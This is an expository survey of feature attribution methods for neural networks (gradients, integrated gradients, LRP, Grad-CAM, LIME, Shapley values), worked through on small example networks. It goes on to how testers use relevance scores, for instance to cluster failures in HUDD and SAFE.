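# Feature relevance methods and the testing of deep neural networks

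## Background: test suites, coverage and the inside of a neural network

Feature relevance methods, also called attribution methods, score each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph that the network labels "boat", the result is usually a heatmap in which the pixels that most supported the label appear in red. Researchers developed these methods to explain single decisions. But before a network steers a car or reads a medical scan, software testers want to know how thoroughly their tests have exercised what it learned. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many measures of this thoroughness, and a few of them use relevance or importance scores.

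### What a network computes

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. In a feed-forward network, numbers travel in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier has one output neuron per class, and its label is the class whose neuron has the largest value. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples to reduce the error.

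Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Two inputs feed three hidden neurons, which feed three more, and all biases are zero. The first input has weights 4, 0 and −1 to the three neurons, and the second has weights 1, −2 and 1. For the input (0, 1), the sums are 1, −2 and 1, and the ReLU turns them into the activations (1, 0, 1). The weights into the next layer are (2, 3, −1) from the first neuron, (−7, 6, 4) from the second and (1, −5, 9) from the third. The second neuron's activation is zero, so its weights add nothing to the sums, which are 3, −2 and 8. The resulting activations are (3, 0, 8).

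The input (0, −1) produces activations of (0, 2, 0) in the first hidden layer and (0, 12, 8) in the next. The two inputs activate entirely different neurons in the first hidden layer, although the network applies the same arithmetic to both.

The activations of a hidden layer are the network's internal representation of the input at that layer. In an image classifier, the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and the later layers to larger parts, such as noses or wheels.

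### Why accuracy on held-out data is weak evidence

Developers usually set aside part of their labelled data before training and measure how often the trained network is right on this held-out set. This gives a fair estimate of the average error rate on further data from the same source, but safety-critical use requires more than this estimate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from behaviour in a test: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent the inputs of deployment, and results that hold beyond the particular test items.

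Sample size alone limits what testing can establish. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3 in 10,000. A camera that classifies many frames a second could still make frequent mistakes at a rate below that. Average accuracy can also hide failures in the cases that matter. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Such an attack can have high average accuracy yet identify no records when the analyst allows very few false alarms.

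Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data. For example, a hospital may photograph skin lesions with different equipment from that used for the training images. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that shifts in how data are acquired can make a model fail silently, meaning that it keeps producing labels and nothing marks them as wrong.

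*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures the effect for classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. It uses AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets as its training data, but 0.912 when the researchers kept whole datasets out of training. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose roughly thirtyfold, from about 3 in 1,000 to about 88 in 1,000, which the ordinary held-out test did not reveal.

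Even without such a shift, a network can fail on inputs very close to ones it handles well. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. To make one, an attacker typically computes how the network's error changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error. *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) reproduces a picture of a traffic light that a classifier labels "lipstick" after a change too small to notice. A random held-out sample will almost never contain such a picture, so accuracy on the sample can stay high even if every image in it has an adversarial example close by.

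Alshareef concludes that accuracy, precision and recall on test data cannot provide the assurance that safety work requires. The rubric in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly ranks a team that has looked only at held-out performance below one that has tested under conditions approximating real-world variability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose models that matched the benchmark scores of more reliable ones but were error-prone in use. Held-out accuracy is still useful, but testers also want a way to tell what their tests have and have not reached, and ordinary software engineering has one.

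### Suites, oracles and coverage in ordinary software

A test suite is the set of inputs on which testers run a program. To learn anything from a run, they also need a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle for a program that squares numbers is a line of algebra, but many real systems have no such rule, so a person has to judge the output.

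Networks mostly fall into that last group, because if somebody could write down the rule for recognising a pedestrian, there would be little reason to train a network. People then have to supply the labels, at a cost. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore* that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program file is malicious without running it. Adversarial examples appeal to testers partly because the original label can serve as the oracle, since an alteration too small for a person to see leaves the correct label unchanged.

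Coverage measures how much of an agreed list of items a test suite has exercised, usually as a percentage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to the aviation software standard of the time, treats it as the criterion for when to stop testing. There are several kinds of coverage, and some require more thorough testing than others.

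Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues use a two-line program to show how weak this requirement is. The program divides z by x if x is above 1 and y is 0. It then adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is above 1. The single test x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every statement, but it would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

Branch coverage, which the tutorial calls decision coverage, requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false. For the decision "A or B", a test with A true and B false and another with both false meet this requirement. But B is false in both tests, so they would give the same results if the decision were just "A".

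Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring tests to show that each condition can independently change the outcome. For "A or B", three tests are enough: one with only A true, one with only B true, and one with neither true. Comparing the first test with the third shows the effect of A, and comparing the second with the third shows the effect of B. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Across five pieces of airborne equipment, two logical expressions had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at a hundred tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC might need as few as 37 tests. The standard required MC/DC for the most critical class of airborne software.

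Full coverage does not show that a program is correct. In the aviation scheme, engineers write tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code those tests ran. A part that no test ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that does something nobody asked for. According to the standard's explanatory notes, code counts as exercised only if somebody has compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it, so coverage also depends on the oracle.

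### Why a network has no control flow to cover

The program that runs a network multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU, then repeats these steps for the next layer. Nearly every input runs all of this code, because what the network learned is in the weights and not in the control flow. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but raised fewer than 10% of the neurons above their activation threshold. Full statement coverage is therefore no evidence that a network has been tested well. The two inputs to the small network above, for example, run identical code but have no active neuron in common in the first hidden layer.

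A ReLU is itself a kind of branch, as it either passes its sum on or blocks it. But the number of possible on/off patterns quickly grows too large for any test suite to cover. Six neurons allow at most 64 patterns, and a hundred allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

There is also a difference of meaning, and I think it is the harder of the two problems to get around.

A programmer writes a line of code for a purpose, so a test that runs a new line exercises new functionality. Alshareef observes that a test that activates a new neuron does not necessarily do so, because what the model has learned may lie in the whole pattern of activations across a layer.

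Failures often arise from unusual combinations of features. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network mistakes a red nose for part of a car, testers won't find the error until they try a picture of a clown. Earlier tests may have activated each neuron many times, but never both together. Researchers have since proposed coverage criteria that count neurons, combinations of neurons, or patterns extracted from whole layers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on these criteria and their uses. All such criteria are based on the assumption that testers are more likely to find errors if they cover more of a model's behaviour.

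### Three meanings of "feature"

The literature on explanation and the literature on testing both speak of features, and they often mean different things.

An input feature is a component of what the model receives, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table. People can usually understand one by looking at it.

A latent feature is a pattern in the activations of a hidden layer, generally spread over many neurons. In the small network, the sum of the first and third neurons of the first hidden layer could serve as one. It equals 2 for the input (0, 1) and 0 for (0, −1). In practice, analysts extract such patterns with statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. These directions may not correspond to anything a person would name. Usage is loose here too, and Sun and colleagues call any set of neurons within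 a layer a "feature".

In recent work on language models, "feature" often means a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the activations of the model under study. The autoencoder represents each set of activations as a combination of these directions. There are commonly many more directions than neurons in the layer, but training keeps all but a few of their coefficients at zero for any one input. These directions are also latent features, but the autoencoder's design and training data help determine which ones exist.

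### Sensitivity and relevance, local and global

Feature scores can measure sensitivity or relevance. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a feature changed a little. Relevance is how much the feature contributed to the model's actual output. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two questions about an image: "what makes this image more/less a car?" for sensitivity, and "what makes this image a car?" for relevance.

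Sensitivity and relevance can highlight different parts of the same image. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, computed both for an image of a scooter. Sensitivity was high on the empty street, where adding motorcycle-like shapes would have raised the model's score, while relevance was high on the parts of the scooter itself.

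Scores also differ in whether they concern one input (local) or a whole dataset (global). One global score is the Sobol index, which *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the share of the output's variance that comes from a given feature or set of features.

A linear model shows the differences clearly. Suppose the output is 3a + b, where a is 1 when the input contains a rare item and 0 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for a common item. Suppose also that the rare item occurs in one input in a thousand and the common one in half of them, independently. Sensitivity here is the square of each weight, and relevance is the weight times the feature's value. The scores are as follows.

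| Score | a (rare item) | b (common item) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, for any input | 9 | 1 |
| Relevance, input with only the common item | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance, input with both items | 3 | 1 |
| Sobol index, whole dataset | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The relevance scores in each row add up to the model's output for that input, 1 in one case and 4 in the other. Sensitivity is the same for every input only because the model is linear; in a deep network it changes as ReLUs switch on and off.

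The rare item is the interesting one for a tester because it contributes at least three quarters of the output when it occurs, even though its relevance is zero on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and its global score makes it look negligible. A test suite of a few hundred inputs could easily contain no case of it, and no relevance score computed on those inputs would reveal the omission.

Relevance scores describe inputs that the model has already processed, and they usually divide the output among the input features. Montavon and colleagues state that they seek a functional understanding of the model and do not try to explain its internal representations. Coverage requires a list of things inside the model that is fixed before testing begins and includes those that no test has reached. Can a tester use scores that measure what mattered for a decision to find what remains untested?

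## Scoring input features

Every attribution method takes a trained network f and one input x, and scores each feature of x. For a classifier, f is usually the value of one class's output neuron before the softmax step, which turns the output values into probabilities. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) finds that many of these methods share the idea that a feature matters if removing it would change the output. They differ in what counts as removal and in how they divide a change that several features cause together.

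A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show the differences:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

y = 2h₁ + h₂

For the input x = (3, 1), the hidden activations are 4 and 1, so y = 9. The methods below give different answers for how much of this 9 is due to x₁ and how much to x₂.

### Gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes. Computing it for all features takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Training uses the same procedure, so every deep learning library includes it, but the user needs access to the weights. A saliency map displays the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods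 for Deep Neural Networks* that this discards the sign, so the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Gradient times input keeps the sign and also takes account of how large the feature is:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the worked network, both hidden neurons are active. Raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to the output through h₁ and 1 through h₂, so its gradient is 3. Raising x₂ by one unit adds 2 through h₁ and subtracts 2 through h₂, so its gradient is 0. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for x₁ and 1 × 0 = 0 for x₂.

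The method is fast and has no settings to choose. Its main weakness is saturation, which occurs when a feature has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer change the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x.

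Scores can also jump when an input barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As x rises just past 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to about 10, although the output barely changes.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The user first picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

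Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

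In the example network with a zero baseline, the path runs through the points (3α, α). The sums at the hidden neurons are 4α and α, which are both positive for α > 0, so the gradient stays at (3, 0) and the scores are again (9, 0).

The choice of baseline can change the scores considerably. From the baseline (1, 2), where y = 6, h₂ is off for the first three quarters of the path. The scores become 4.5 and −1.5, which add up to the difference of 3. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show the same effect with the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores ½, while with (1, 0), x₂ scores 1 and x₁ scores 0. They consider both answers valid because each explains the difference from its own baseline. A black baseline can also hide the role of a black pixel in the input, which scores 0 because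 its value doesn't change along the path.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per input. They justify the method more with axioms than with experiments, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Another, completeness, is most useful when the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

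### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of their shares in turn, until it reaches the input. Let zᵢⱼ be the activation of neuron i times its weight to neuron j, and let zⱼ be the whole sum at neuron j, including any bias. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

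Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. With ε close to 0, the worked network takes two steps:

1. The output of 9 is the sum of 8 from h₁ and 1 from h₂, so h₁ receives a relevance of 8 and h₂ receives 1.
2. The sum at h₁ is 3 + 1, so its relevance of 8 splits into 6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The sum at h₂ is 3 − 2, so its relevance of 1 splits into 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂.

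The totals are 9 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The relevance in every layer adds up to 9, a property called conservation. Any biases in a network absorb some of the relevance, as does ε. *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains that ε absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. If ε were 1, h₁ would pass on four fifths of its relevance, but h₂ would pass on only half, because its contributions of 3 and −2 add up to only 1.

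Ancona and colleagues prove that in a network whose only activation function is the ReLU, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. An active ReLU outputs its input sum unchanged, so when the rule divides by that sum, it cancels the activation multiplied in at the layer above. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) supports this result. It compared the two methods on networks trained on seven tabular datasets, and their error scores were identical on six. The epsilon rule with a negligible ε therefore adds little to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues also found that the rule failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid activations, which do not output 0 for an input of 0.

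The positive-contributions rule is a real alternative. It divides relevance only among the neurons that pushed the sum upwards, where z⁺ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

In the worked network, h₁ still passes 6 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. But x₂ lowered h₂, so x₁ receives all of h₂'s relevance. The scores are (7, 2), which add up to 9. Having no negative scores makes heatmaps clean but hides any evidence against the class.

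The positive rule also shows why Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP breaks implementation invariance. If the inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness, someone could build the same function with an extra layer that computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₂, so that h₂ = ReLU(u − 3v). The positive rule would now send all the relevance through u and split it 3 to 1 between x₁ and x₂, giving scores of (6.75, 2.25). The epsilon rule would still give (9, 0), since in a ReLU network it inherits the gradient's invariance.

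Shrikumar and colleagues introduced a closely related method, DeepLIFT. It runs the network once on a reference input, records every activation, and then passes back the difference between the actual and reference outputs. In its basic form (the "Rescale" rule), it also gives (9, 0) here, because an input of zeros leaves every neuron at 0. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually approximates integrated gradients well with a single backward pass, but that it failed in recurrent networks, which multiply activations by one another.

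### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) applies to convolutional networks, the type that long dominated image recognition. A convolutional layer consists of channels. Each channel slides one small filter across the image and produces a grid of activations, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer. It gives each channel k a weight wₖ, the gradient of the class output with respect to that channel's activations, averaged over the grid. The score of a grid position p is then

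L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p))

where Aₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at p. The outer ReLU removes positions that count against the class, and the software enlarges the grid to lay it over the picture.

Grad-CAM needs no baseline and takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its map is coarse. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last grid has 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each position stands for a block of about 32 × 32 pixels.

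To apply Grad-CAM to the example network, which has no grid, one can treat h₁ and h₂ as two channels with a single position each. The channel weights are 2 and 1, so the score at that position is 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. The position covers both inputs, so Grad-CAM cannot divide the 9 between x₁ and x₂.

### Occlusion and LIME

The methods so far all need gradients or weights. Occlusion needs only the ability to run the model, so it also works on a model that a company offers as an online service. It replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records how far the output falls:

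Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

In the worked example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 9 to 2, so x₁ scores 7. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 9, so x₂ scores 0. The occlusion scores add up to 7, which leaves 2 of the output unattributed.

A tester can explain an occlusion score in one sentence, but the method needs a separate run for every feature. Ancona and colleagues mention a variant that can take hours for one image. Covering patches of pixels saves time but affects the result. In their example, the heatmap focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. Saturation is also a problem. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing only one changes nothing, so both score 0.

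LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes features in random combinations. A mask z has a 1 for each feature that stays and a 0 for each that goes. LIME runs the model on many masked inputs and fits a linear formula to the outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ)²

where f(z) is the model's output for the masked input. The weight π(z) is larger for masks that remove less, and the fitted coefficients φᵢ are the scores. For images, the features are usually patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

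Two features allow only four masks. The worked network outputs 0 with both features removed, 9 with x₁ alone, 2 with x₂ alone, and 9 with both. If all four masks have equal weight, LIME's best fit gives scores of (8, 1). If each removed feature cuts a mask's weight to a third, the fit gives (7.5, 0.5). As the weight concentrates further on masks close to the original, the scores approach (7, 0), the occlusion result. The scores therefore depend partly on how the user defines closeness. With more features, LIME can only sample the masks, so two runs on the same input may give different scores.

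### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Applied to a model, the players are the d input features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. The features join one at a time in random order. Each feature's score is the average amount by which the output changes when it joins:

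φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i. In the worked network, the two features can join in only two orders. If x₁ joins first, the output goes from 0 to 9, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ joins first, the output goes from 0 to 2, and x₁ then adds 7. Averaging over the two orders gives 8 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

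The attraction is a uniqueness theorem. Once v is fixed, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total.
- Interchangeable features get equal scores.
- A feature that never changes anything gets 0.
- The scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores.

The theorem does not specify how to choose v, and Sarpong and Commey think this choice is often the most consequential. A user can replace absent features with values from other records, or average over the records that match the features still present. The two approaches are equivalent only if the features are independent. In a table of patients, the first may pair a toddler's weight with an adult's height, an input unlike anything in training.

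Exact computation requires evaluating v on all 2ᵈ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate. KernelSHAP, part of the SHAP family of methods, runs the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models made of decision trees. Images still require a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that a 100 × 100 pixel image would need 10,000 runs for a single order.

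"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows that two principled methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each input. The paper calls it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Scores for (x₁, x₂) | What the user needs | Passes through the network |
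|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (9, 0) | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | (9, 0) | Weights, baseline | 20 to 300 of each |
| LRP, epsilon rule | (9, 0) | Weights, a rule for each type of layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| LRP, positive rule | (7, 2) | Weights, a rule for each type of layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | 9, undivided | Activations and gradients of a convolutional layer | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
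| Occlusion | (7, 0) | Outputs, baseline | 1 forward per feature, plus 1 |
| LIME | (8, 1) to (7, 0) | Outputs, baseline, weighting of masks | User's choice of forward passes |
| Shapley values | (8, 1) | Outputs, baseline or sample of data | 2ᵈ forward, fewer with sampling |

The standard methods have changed little in recent years. Sarpong and Commey open their survey with six, all from 2015 to 2017: integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT. The choice of method depends mostly on the type of model. For convolutional image classifiers, Grad-CAM is the usual first choice because it takes little compute and is easy to read, and integrated gradients or LRP can add pixel-level detail.

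Shapley methods are the usual choice for tabular data, with TreeSHAP used for models made of decision trees. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Dejl and colleagues compared their own method on tabular data with nine others. Four were LIME or Shapley methods such as SHAP, and the rest were gradient methods, LRP and DeepLIFT. These baselines show which methods count as serious competitors in research, but they are only indirect evidence of what practitioners use.

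Some of these methods are harder to apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers rely on attention, which multiplies activations by one another to combine information from different parts of the input. Gradient methods work on transformers without modification, but the original LRP rules do not cover such products, and researchers have since written additional rules for attention. Dejl and colleagues left LRP out of their tests on transformers for tabular data because their software did not support it. They also dropped KernelSHAP and LIME from some experiments because these methods required too much computation. Long texts require even more, since every word or part of a word is a feature.

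The choice matters in practice as well as in toy networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Faithfulness checks, which test whether the scores match what the model uses, can rule out some methods but do not show which baseline to use.

### Contributions that cancel

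Four of the methods in the table give x₂ a score of 0, yet x₂ affects both hidden neurons. It contributes +2 to the output through h₁ and −2 through h₂. These contributions sum to 0, as they would for a feature the network ignores.

The cancellation lasts only while h₂ is active. With x₁ fixed at 3, y stays at 9 as x₂ rises from 1 to 1.5. Above 1.5, h₂ is inactive, so only the route through h₁ remains and y increases by 2 per unit of x₂. A tester who took the zero to mean that x₂ was irrelevant, and stopped varying it, would miss this change.

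The other scores do not reveal the conflict either. The positive rule's score of 2 counts only the contribution through h₁. The Shapley value of 1 averages two contributions of x₂: 2 when it is added first, with h₂ off, and 0 when it is added second.

Shrikumar and colleagues described cancellation years ago. The positive and negative inputs to a neuron can offset each other exactly, and a simple rule then passes no importance back to either. Their RevealCancel rule scores the positive and negative inputs as two groups and averages the effect of adding each group before and after the other. At h₂ this gives +2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, so the totals for the worked network are (8, 1), the same as the Shapley values. This removes the zero, but x₂'s score still combines a positive and a negative contribution in one number.

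Something similar happens in image classifiers. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) describes an experiment that passed positive and negative relevance back separately. Both were high at the same locations on the object, and much of the relevance canceled out when they were added.

Dejl and colleagues illustrate such conflicts with a hypothetical neuron that computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) to estimate the risk of a heart attack. The first input records chest pain, and the second records that the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both symptoms are present, the output is 0 and gradient methods give both a score of 0, although the output would be 0.9 with chest pain alone. When they tried to measure how common these conflicts are, they found that on their test data an average of 49% of the neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks and 30% of those in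 transformers were in conflict.

These percentages are rough. They count inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, which could include some that received no positive contribution, and they leave out active neurons such as h₂, where the cancellation is only partial. They also cover cancellation between different features at one neuron, whereas in the worked network x₂ cancels itself along two routes.

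Their own method, Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), keeps a positive and a negative score for every feature. For the worked network, it gives x₂ a positive score of 2 and a negative score of 2, information that the single scores lose. Subtracting one from the other gives zero again. They also tested how well the combined scores predicted changes in the output when features were perturbed. With its middle setting, CAFE's error on a set of home-loan records was 11.89, against 14.52 for gradient times input, but on a set of census records the two were practically equal (27.549 and 27.554). Conflicts may therefore be common without always making the final scores much less accurate.

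The closest parallel to x₂ comes from language models. *AtP* (2024) studies a fast, gradient-based way of estimating how much each internal component of a model matters. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the two effects have opposite signs, the estimate for an important component can be near zero. The proposed correction, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, makes a separate estimate each time, and combines the results. Blocking one neuron at a time does the same for the worked network, where x₂ scores +2 without h₂ and −2 without h₁. The correction works because it treats the routes inside the network separately, which a single score for each input feature cannot do.

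## What attribution has been used for in testing, and what it leaves undone

Testers have mostly applied relevance scores to inputs a network has already processed, often ones it got wrong. The scores help them diagnose failures, sort failures by cause, choose more images to label, and raise an alarm when a self-driving car may be about to misbehave. None of these uses identifies which parts of the network's learned behaviour no test has reached.

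### Finding what a network wrongly relies on

A network can learn to use a feature that happens to occur with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. Held-out data from the same source usually contain the same coincidence, so accuracy stays high. A heatmap can expose the problem by showing that the network is using the wrong part of the image.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) uses an example from the Grad-CAM paper. A classifier trained on data with a severe gender imbalance could label most female doctors as nurses. Someone looking through the heatmaps of the errors would see that they kept highlighting long hair. Engineers could then add pictures of long-haired doctors to the training set and retrain.

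Interpreting heatmaps takes a lot of human attention. A heatmap marks a place in one image, and a person has to decide what about that place matters. If the head is highlighted, for example, the relevant feature could be the hair, the face or a hat. The person also has to notice the same feature in enough images to suspect a pattern. Fahmy and colleagues call the process expensive and error-prone.

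Even careful readers may learn little from attribution. In *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab (2024) compared two existing explanation techniques with her own method, which describes failures by higher-level features of the input. She collected 48 questionnaires from expert assessors about failures on two classification tasks. In 28% of cases, the assessors found none of the explanations useful.

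### Grouping failures by cause

Fahmy and colleagues built a tool called HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) to reduce the manual work. They developed it with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for cars, and it works as follows:

1. For every test image that the network got wrong, LRP starts from the network's output and scores every neuron in every hidden layer.
2. HUDD rescales each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1, then computes the distance between the score maps of every pair of images.
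3. A clustering algorithm starts with each image on its own and repeatedly merges the groups that are most alike.
4. HUDD does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
5. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common.

Fahmy and colleagues expect a network to rely on the same neurons when it fails on different images for the same reason. They use hidden layers because these tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background, and they score the neurons in those layers with a form of LRP's positive rule.

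One network analysed with HUDD classifies a driver's gaze into eight directions. It misclassified 5,371 test images, which HUDD sorted into 16 clusters. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Another cluster contained images of eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. The network had given these images several different wrong labels, so sorting the failures by label would have split them up.

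An engineer who looks at five images per cluster would inspect 80 images for the gaze network instead of 5,371. Across the six networks in the study, the engineer would inspect between 1.5% and 23% of the failures.

To check whether the clusters matched real causes, Fahmy and colleagues used simulated images whose properties, such as head angle and eye opening, they knew exactly. They listed in advance the values likely to cause trouble, such as a head turned fully to one side. A cluster passed if one of these properties varied at most half as much within it as among all failures, and if the property's average in the cluster was close to a listed value. The pass rate was 87% for gaze, 88% for head pose, and 57% for a network that detects whether the eyes are closed.

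The clusters that failed this check were also informative. For the closed-eye network, some contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, a trait the simulator had no setting for. For head pose, two showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) includes an LRP heatmap for a head-pose image in which the mouth had a large influence. This is only one image, but it is consistent with the network using the mouth, in part, to estimate head pose.

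A looser check in the same study is less convincing. A cluster passed if any property varied at most half as much within it as among all failures, and 96% of the clusters for a network that locates facial landmarks passed. Each of these clusters had about 22 images and could pass on any of 54 coordinates. A random group of 22 images would pass on a given coordinate roughly 3% of the time, so some clusters could have passed by luck. Fahmy and colleagues report no comparison with random groups.

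Relevance may not be necessary for grouping failures. HUDD compares them using whole layers of relevance scores, and a single layer of AlexNet, the design behind the gaze network, has 43,264 scores. The 5,371 failures form about 14 million pairs to compare. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) notes how much computation this takes and introduces SAFE, which groups failures without using the internals of the failing network. SAFE passes the images through a separate network, trained on a large public image collection, and clusters them by the similarity of the features that network extracts.

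Attaoui and colleagues then compared 99 combinations of features and clustering methods, including ones based on relevance heatmaps. They created failures with known causes so they could count how often a cluster mixed different causes. The best combination was of the SAFE type. In the best-performing combinations, on average 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared a cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes.

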